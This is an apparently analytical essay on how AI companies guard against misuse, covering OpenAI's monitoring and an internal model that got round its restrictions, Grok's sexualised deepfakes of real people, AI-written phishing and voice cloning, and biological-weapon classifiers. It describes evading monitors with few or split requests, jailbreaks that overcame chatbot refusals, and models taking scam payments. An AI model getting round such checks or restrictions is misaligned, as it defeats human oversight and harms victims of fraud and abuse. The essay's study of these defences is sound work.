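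Classifiers carry over least to new kinds of danger. By 2022 OpenAI had built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, but a classifier trained on examples of harassment can't be expected to flag a question about growing a virus. However, OpenAI found that erotic content was correlated with misuse, so a classifier for one kind of content may still point reviewers to accounts that deserve a closer look. The tools for labelling examples and testing classifiers can also be reused. And a general-purpose model that applies written rules, as GPT-4 did by 2024, could in principle check for a new danger as soon as someone writes the rule, though the company would still need experts to write it and realistic cases to test it on.

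### The careful user

Many abusers are easy to catch because they are busy or careless. One scam network in the February report was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and a few of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A person planning a catastrophic attack, by contrast, might send very few requests and word them innocently.

Suppose a monitoring system flags each of an abuser's requests independently with probability p, and one flag triggers a review. If the abuser sends n requests, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of p, and the lower value represents a user who words requests more carefully.

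| Requests sent | Chance of a flag if p = 2% | Chance of a flag if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 92% |

A system that flags only one request in fifty will almost certainly catch the scammer who sends 500, but will probably miss the person who sends ten. It would have to flag about 26% of individual requests, 13 times as many, to have a 95% chance of catching that person. Methods that rely on volume alone, such as limits on how many requests an account can make, would have no effect on someone who sends so few. The real odds are better than in the table if the abuser belongs to a network, because one flagged account may lead investigators to the rest, but this does not help them catch a lone attacker.

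Even people who attract attention can be hard to judge. The group that approached American officials used a small number of accounts, and OpenAI said the group's requests sometimes looked like ordinary recruitment messages. Its fake corporate identity, combined with an interest in geopolitics, exposed the group. Conversations about violence are also hard to judge, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also discuss violence in connection with news, history and fiction.

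AI would help novices most. A novice who needs guidance at every step would have to send many requests and probably word some of them badly, so monitoring could work fairly well against novices. An expert who lacks one piece of information would be much harder to find, but would also need the model less.

### Tests made from real incidents

OpenAI has also learned from incidents that no malicious user caused. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes got round restrictions while pursuing its task, in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. When it improved the model's results on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in real use.

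The company also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it, because a series of actions can lead to a forbidden result even when each looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

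This is good evidence that a company can learn from incidents, but it concerns the model's own conduct, not misuse by users. The replays also covered situations like the ones that prompted the new safeguards, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar failures. The monitor may be more widely useful than the tests. Users who want forbidden help also split their requests into harmless-looking pieces, and a monitor that reads the whole sequence might detect their overall purpose. But if someone spread the pieces over several accounts, OpenAI would first have to work out that the accounts were linked.

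OpenAI could learn this way because the failures happened during restricted use, where staff could examine them and pause the model before anything worse happened. With a biological attack, the first incident might be a catastrophe, so a company would have to build its tests from suspicious conversations and failed attempts, and it could use only those its monitoring had caught.

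## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Only a few staff saw the failures of OpenAI's experimental model, but everyone on X could see Grok's. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has its own account on X, the social network that Musk also controls. Users can give it instructions by tagging it in a post. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. Many users told Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

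The trend took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January (the 9th by some accounts), X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily banned Grok.

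### Counting the images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, to be sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. That scales up to about three million images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

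Sampling error could shift the first estimate by only about 1%. The second is based on so few images that any figure from 19,000 to 28,000 would fit the sample.

The centre's definition matters more than its sampling. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The centre did not consider consent, so the three million include images of people who, like Musk, put themselves in a bikini for a joke.

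Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They ran one AI model over 525,000 images to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that 1.8 million images, or 41% of the total, were sexualised images of women, and considered this conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a separate collection of more than 20,000 images. The lowest of these estimates works out at more than two sexualised images of women per second.

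### How long X took

The speed of the response depends on when one starts the clock:

| Start of the clock | Days to the subscriber limit (8 January) | Days to the ban on edits (14 January) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: a post about Grok undressing women gets 27 million views | over 6 months | over 6 months |
| 29 December: X introduces the feature | 10 | 16 |
| 31 December: Musk posts the bikini picture | 8 | 14 |
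| 5 January: Ofcom contacts X | 3 | 9 |
| 12 January: Ofcom opens its investigation | – | 2 |

The June post comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in February 2026. The investigation found that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on Grok's image generator estimated that it had obeyed about 90% of requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025.

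A known weakness therefore lasted more than six months after users publicised it, but only about two weeks once it became an international scandal. This fits the claim that companies respond to blame. But the abuse was much rarer before December, so even a company that cared only about the victims would have felt more urgency in January.

X's existing defences against child abuse images worked mainly by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal ones. A picture that Grok has just made matches nothing in the database. X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. The defences thus failed to carry over from known child abuse images to newly generated ones, two problems that are much more alike than deepfakes and pathogens.

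### What users could still do

The ban on edits applied worldwide to Grok's account on X. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that a second measure, which stopped users generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, applied only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private, and that the chatbot on X would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still use the app to put real people in revealing clothes.

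So the safeguard was strongest where the public could see the images, as the claim about incentives predicts. Private images can do as much harm. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers turned one plaintiff's school photographs into illegal sexual material and spread it online. The exception for places where the images are legal suggests that xAI worried about the law at least as much as about embarrassment.

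In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine WIRED had found explicit deepfakes of well-known women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualised images of her. Users had prompted Grok to make such images after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. She had first sued in June, for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The evidence includes a video that Asato says showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault.

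Ofcom's investigation was still open nine months after it began. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to keep from children, and X fixed this immediately. The flaw had little to do with Grok, and Ofcom had not yet made any finding on whether X broke the law. The European Commission was also still investigating in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect. Vergnolle points out that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

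### When abuse attracts users

So far, the case mostly supports the claim about incentives. The pictures were very easy to trace to Grok because its own account posted them, and the outcry led to a safeguard. But if companies guard against scandals first, xAI should have had that safeguard before the feature launched. The biggest AI companies typically put strict limits on sexual images of real people, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, but xAI did not.

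xAI had introduced a "spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI loosened its rules on sexual material as part of this push for popularity, and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks.

The scandal evidently didn't drive users away, and it coincided with rapid growth. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. On Apple's chart of free apps, Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. This doesn't prove that the images caused the growth, since Musk was promoting a new model at the time and the head of product didn't mention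 the images. People who download an app out of curiosity may also soon delete it.

Extra business of this kind can remove the incentive to prevent scandals. In the invented example, each scandal cost the company $50 million, so a safeguard that prevented six a year was worth $300 million. If each scandal also brought in $40 million of new business, the same safeguard would be worth only $60 million. If each scandal brought in more than $50 million, the company would lose money by using the safeguard, even if it were free.

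In March 2026, French prosecutors told the American authorities that someone may have deliberately orchestrated the controversy over Grok's images to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*, adds that the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help and accused France of using its courts to interfere with an American business. Musk welcomed the refusal, and had called the French inquiry a "political attack", according to Free Malaysia Today's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, reported that by May France had opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X. The prosecutors' suspicion remains unproven, but the abuse could have been good for business even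 if nobody planned it.

Reputation restrains a company only if it has a reputation for care to lose. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service would probably drop a supplier whose model publicly produced sexualised images of real people. But xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer questions that other chatbots reject, so its weak safeguards had presumably attracted some of its customers. Incentives therefore lead companies to guard against visible abuse only when that abuse costs them more than it earns.

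Lawsuits may yet make this scandal expensive. Baltimore sued in March 2026, and Oregon and Virginia in November, all under consumer protection laws. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", and that limiting image generation to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total would depend heavily on how many it can prove, and any payment would come long after the growth in users.

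### What xAI says

xAI's first response to journalists was that "legacy media lies", according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*. X then warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk, who at first laughed off the trend, later denied knowing of any naked images of minors from Grok. He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes the bug when somebody hacks its way round this.

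The company, which has since become part of SpaceX and renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave its fullest reply to the lawsuits in November. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blamed users who broke the terms of service and worked hard to get round the safeguards. It said that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. The company has also sued at least three users whom it accuses of making such material.

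Some abusers traded tricks for getting round Grok's limits, but Grok obeyed an estimated 90% of requests to undress people, which suggests that most users hardly needed them.

The company also says it notifies law enforcement. Oregon's complaint states that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house that also receives OpenAI's reports, and that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. A company that struggles to write usable reports about illegal images would probably also struggle to alert the authorities to a suspected terrorist.

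### xAI's safeguards against catastrophic misuse

In some ways, xAI was as lax about weapons as it was about users undressing people in images. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). Siddiqui and colleagues found that its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, its size is better evidence that xAI neglected catastrophic misuse than that it neglected deepfakes.

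Yet xAI had specific safeguards against weapons before it stopped Grok from undressing people, the reverse of the order we would expect if incentives steered safeguards toward visible everyday abuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) describes training the model to refuse requests that would help someone develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports tests of a filter for requests about restricted biological and chemical knowledge. xAI dated its written safety framework 31 December 2025, the day Musk posted the bikini picture.

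Outsiders could not easily tell whether these early safeguards worked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* said that xAI did not explain what its filters were or how good they were, and called its claims about refusals dubious. According to xAI's own *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026), the model gave almost no harmful answers in ordinary chat but broke the rules in 30% of cases when tested as an agent that carried out tasks with software tools.

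Independent tests of biological safeguards gave mixed results at first. *RefusalBench* found that Grok 4.20 was the best of 18 leading models at telling dangerous biology requests from harmless ones, but only seventh in how often it refused. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research and 61 legitimate ones. Across 16 combinations of model and software, AI agents refused between 1% and 62% of the hazardous tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company's account of the same test, reports that Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused less than 20% of them.

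Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, did much better. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that it refused every dangerous biology request in one internal test. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that it refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks, so about two in five still got through, and completed 64.8% of the legitimate ones. No other model scored above 50% on both measures. LatchBio called this the best result it had measured and a significant improvement on the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested.

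xAI thus strengthened a safeguard against catastrophic misuse within about three weeks of publishing the model card, without any attack or scandal to prompt it. A public ranking may have given it a reason to, since it promptly advertised the result. The company may also have tuned the model to do well on this particular test, in which case the improvement might not extend to dangers that the test leaves out.

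There is little sign that xAI learned any of this from the undressing scandal. It recruited more safety staff afterwards, but one of the advertised jobs was to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. The biological filter came before the scandal. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the biology, which a classifier for nude images would not improve.

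## AI-written scams and cloned voices

Grok posted its sexualised images from its own account, so everyone knew which company to blame, but scam messages don't show which company's AI produced them. Scams are nevertheless probably the most common everyday abuse. *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), a press release from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cites an FBI figure of $893 million lost to AI-related scams in 2025. The true figure may be higher, because many victims cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. If AI companies guard best against the most common abuse, their defences against fraud should be among their strongest.

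### Phishing emails for older people

In 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested whether leading chatbots would help with phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords or bank details. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for emails to deceive older people. The chatbots mostly refused openly fraudulent requests, but the reporters easily overcame the refusals, and all six wrote deceptive emails.

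The reporters picked nine emails, written by five of the chatbots, that seemed most likely to fool someone. Heiding sent one to three of them to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to join a behavioural study about emails. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

Counted per email rather than per person, the success rate was 4.5%, or 12 of the 268 emails, as Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*. Reuters cites a 5.8% success rate for millions of test emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent to their own employees. The two groups of recipients were very different, but nothing here suggests that the chatbots were unusually persuasive. An earlier experiment is better evidence that chatbots can match skilled people. Heiding (2026) reports in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*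 that personalised emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group.

The Reuters study was too small to compare the chatbots with one another. In a separate test of 240 requests, Heiding and Lermen found Claude and GPT-5 the least willing to help. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four types of request tested.

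OpenAI had known about the problem for more than two years. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company acknowledged that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails and said it had trained its models to refuse such malicious requests. Google, by contrast, retrained Gemini after Reuters told it what the chatbot had written and was about to name the company. One case can't establish a pattern, however.

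### Later tests of chatbots

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute got more reassuring results. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses. Only 5.6% of the responses contained material a criminal could use immediately, and 88.5% were refusals or generic information. The share of usable responses was 22.5% for models altered to remove their safeguards, so the safeguards evidently do some good. But Mai and colleagues fixed all their prompts in advance, whereas the Reuters reporters could keep adapting their requests, as a real scammer would.

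Among tests of current models, the closest to the Reuters test dates from November 2026. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller on Facebook Marketplace who offers free patio furniture but wants a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations, or 61%. Out of 120 conversations each, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got paid in 99, GPT-6.1 in 90 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 25, while Grok 4.7 refused every time.

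These figures are weak evidence of how many people would pay, because the same model played both seller and buyer, and the buyer's instructions mentioned a simulation. The seller's instructions also never included the word "scam" or stated that the furniture didn't exist, so a model could reasonably have assumed it was working for an honest seller. That excuse is weaker for the 133 conversations in which the model recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway.

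Grok had readily written phishing emails for Reuters a year earlier. The two tests are too different to show that xAI improved its defences against fraud in general, but a model can clearly refuse to help with this particular scam. However, refusing would also deny help to an honest seller with the same instructions. Opus usually found a better solution. In 88 conversations it kept selling but agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived, which would suit an honest seller but be useless to a thief.

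### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning companies have an easier problem in one respect, because they can check for the speaker's consent without having to judge what the user will do with the voice.

In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only had users tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had slightly better safeguards, but the investigators could still get round them. Consumer Reports also wanted companies to block audio containing common scam phrases, as Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* notes.

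In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they confirm consent and how many users they had flagged for fraud. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had comprehensive safeguards, including automated and human reviews and a block on cloning celebrities and public figures (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). The block covers the people whose fake voices are most likely to make the news, but it does not protect parents from a fraudster using the cloned voice of a daughter who isn't well known.

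In July 2026, campaigners ran a test similar to Consumer Reports' on Speechify, one of the six companies. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general, describes how testers got Speechify to clone the voices of a private individual and a public figure. They also got Speechify's voices to read out scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. By then the company asked users to read a set text aloud as well as tick a box, but the federation alleges that this check is easy to evade. If the allegations are right, Speechify still lacked an effective safeguard 16 months after Consumer Reports had criticised it by name.

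### The scammers whom companies catch

AI companies do act against some scammers. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught people using Claude for phishing campaigns and banned them. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that criminals increasingly use AI at every stage of a fraud.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most used ChatGPT to do familiar work faster, such as translating messages and writing posts for fake investment firms. In February 2026, OpenAI described two more operations, both very likely Cambodian. One ran a fake dating agency that targeted young Indonesian men, first with an automated chatbot and then with human staff. The other posed as law firms and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams, for a 15% "service fee". OpenAI could not verify its estimates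 of the damage, which it based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This is a benefit, but the ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because a person checking for a scam asks about one message, while a scammer can send that message to thousands of people.

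Bans may also miss a lot of abuse. Three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT there. One called it the AI tool scammers used most.

### Why the defences are weak

Much of the difficulty is technical. Heiding and Lermen point out that a fraudulent message and a legitimate one can be identical in form. A real charity might invite pensioners to click on a link and read about its work, and a fake one could use the same words. The difference is whether the charity exists, which a chatbot usually can't tell from the request. A company that blocked every such email would turn away honest fundraisers, debt collectors and delivery firms.

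Those false positives cost the company business. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that AI companies have to balance blocking too much against blocking too little to stay competitive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company with the loosest rules has an advantage in attracting users.

A company would have more reason to accept this cost if people blamed it for the scams, but they seldom can. A grandmother who has wired bail money to a fraudster may realise that the voice on the phone was fake, but she has no way of knowing which company's software made it. Mai and colleagues note that even incident reports rarely specify the model. The harm is visible, since Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to figures that the Consumer Federation of America cites, but that total does not show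 how much any particular AI company contributed.

Weak defences against scams count against the broad claim that companies defend best against common everyday abuse, but they fit the narrower claim that companies defend best against abuse that embarrasses them. Phishing emails alone can't show which matters more, the difficulty of tracing an email to a company's model or the technical difficulty of blocking it, because both predict poor defences. Voice cloning is a better test, because a company can ask for proof of consent without having to tell honest words from dishonest ones. Four of the six voice-cloning companies still relied on the user's own declaration. Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for that, though another possible explanation is that a proper check would have inconvenienced honest customers.

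Banks have to build defences because scammers target their staff and customers. BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that it blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month. One volunteer in the phishing study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had once given his card details to a real scammer, and his bank stopped the $200 payment. The inoculation argument predicts this kind of response, but it does little to protect against other kinds of threat, since a bank's check on unusual payments will not stop somebody from making a pathogen.

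### When stopping scams costs money

Social networks are easier to blame, since victims usually know where they saw an advertisement. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article. The article concerns an advertising platform rather than AI safeguards, and scam advertisements need not involve AI. But it describes in unusual detail a company whose income depends partly on the abuse it is supposed to stop.

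Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its automated systems flagged many of the fraudsters, but Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimated probability of fraud was at least 95%. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices instead.

This threshold is cautious. Banning only at 95% certainty makes sense if losing one honest advertiser is as bad as tolerating 19 fraudsters. If p is the probability of fraud, B the harm from banning an honest advertiser and C the harm from leaving a fraudulent one alone, a ban is worthwhile when pC is greater than (1 − p)B. At p = 0.95, the two sides are equal when B is 19 times C. The higher prices complicate this, because they deter some of the fraudsters whom Meta doesn't ban.

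According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Another document put Meta's income from the legally riskiest scam advertisements alone at $3.5 billion every six months, while the company expected fines of up to $1 billion. The same document stated that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them. In 2022, when staff had few resources for the problem, Meta told them to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams might upset public figures and advertisers. ElevenLabs' block on cloning famous voices also favors public figures, whatever the reason for it.

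Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a better figure. He also said the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and denied that Meta acted only when forced. By Meta's count, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

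A second article in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, from December 2025, suggests Meta could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

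The abuse made money, which was a bigger obstacle here than attribution, as it perhaps was with Grok's images. A British regulator had already linked Meta's products to 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023.

Chatbot companies earn almost nothing from scams by comparison. In Squire's test, the seller's side of the conversations cost between less than half a cent and about 13 cents for each payment of $35 or $70, so even a very successful scammer would bring in very little revenue. An AI company could turn away every scammer with no noticeable loss of income, but it could lose money by mistakenly blocking honest customers.

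## Safeguards against help with biological weapons

A chatbot company that blocks suspicious emails annoys honest customers and gets little credit for the scams it prevents. The trade-off looks even worse for biological weapons, because students, doctors and scientists ask about viruses for good reasons and no publicly known biological attack has involved AI. Yet in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced elaborate safeguards against such an attack, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about abuse that had already embarrassed them.

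### What Anthropic and OpenAI introduced

Anthropic acted first, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two groups of measures, together called ASL-3. One makes it harder for users to get dangerous help from the model, and the other makes the model's weights harder to steal. The company's safety framework requires both for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

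Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could do that, but it could not rule it out, because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. After releasing the previous model, the company had already decided to protect the next one whether or not the tests showed a need, because it wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected the first version to need a lot of improvement.

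OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for the user. Fortune reported that this was the first product OpenAI had rated "high" for biological risk, which means it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence of this either. It reasoned that its models had already been close to the threshold and that the small improvements in each recent model add up. OpenAI later gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same rating.

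Evidence about the danger was mixed at the time. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises three studies of whether AI helps people without expertise. A randomised trial found no statistically significant benefit for novices doing laboratory work as of mid-2025. Another found that people with AI completed more laboratory tasks, but it was too small to be conclusive. The third found a large benefit for biological work done on a computer.

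The companies therefore paid for safeguards before anyone could be sure they were needed. By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious user help unavailable elsewhere. Because Anthropic had started early, it had already spent more than a year finding faults in its safeguards.

### How the layers work

Because of how they think an attack would unfold, both companies concentrate on stopping universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole field of forbidden questions. Experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes long, error-prone work, and that an amateur would need help repeatedly. A universal jailbreak would let the amateur come back with every new problem, whereas a single forbidden answer obtained by luck would still leave them a long way from a weapon. Anthropic therefore doesn't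 use its safeguards to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

If the experts are right, a novice would probably need more than the ten requests that a monitoring system is likely to miss. OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to probe its model for weeks or months.

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons, and to give no detailed practical help with research that could serve good or bad purposes. People with doctorates relevant to biosafety then wrote difficult prompts to get around this training. The model responded safely to 88% of them, compared with 78% for an earlier model, o4-mini.

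OpenAI also uses two classifiers in sequence. A fast one checks whether a conversation is related to biology. If it is, a slower model reasons about whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and can block it before the user sees it. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of the biological material, and the slower one caught 84% of the dangerous cases in a deliberately difficult set.

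These figures show why layers help. About 12% of the difficult prompts got past the model's training, and the two classifiers together would miss about 20% of dangerous answers. If the layers failed independently, only about 2.4% of difficult prompts would get past all of them. In practice they don't, because wording that fools one layer may well fool the next, so the real figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher. OpenAI also measured each layer on different material, which makes the combined estimate less reliable.

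Safeguards against rare misuse are hard to build because developers lack real attacks to learn from, and Anthropic had to train its classifiers without any. It wrote a document it calls a constitution, which sorts possible uses into forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable ones. An AI model then wrote many examples of each kind, and the classifiers learned to tell them apart. This method lets a company build a classifier for a crime that nobody has yet committed, though the invented requests may not resemble those of a real attacker.

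Other measures work after the event. Anthropic runs slower checks on past conversations, which can be more thorough because no user is waiting for an answer. It pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. When it finds a new one, it has a model write many variations and trains the classifier on them, which it expects to take days or weeks. OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police. To test its enforcement system, it fed in two days of traffic from its own testers. The system queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts.

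Both companies also make exceptions for organisations they have vetted. Under OpenAI's plan for trusted access, an approved laboratory would get detailed answers about research that could be used for good or harm, but no help with weapons.

### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers are AI models too, so running them uses computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's research version, which added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model it protected. It also made that model refuse an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19.

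A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a design that needs much less computation. They had found that the original system could miss harmful answers because one of its classifiers read answers without seeing the questions. A single classifier that read both was harder to fool but took about 50% more computation to run. They then added a lighter first check, which sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first check can raise many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself. In the final version, it adds almost no computation because it reads signals that the main model already produces while writing its answer.

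This design needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. If the original 23.7% is a fair starting point, the extra computation would now be around 1%, though the two papers measured somewhat different systems. The new design flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, compared with the 3,800 that the older version would have refused. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single technique that made it answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

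So a narrow classifier can impose little burden. But the number of false positives also depends on how much a company chooses to block. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while staff refined the classifier. Releasing the model sooner helped people who asked about other subjects but disadvantaged those who asked about biology.

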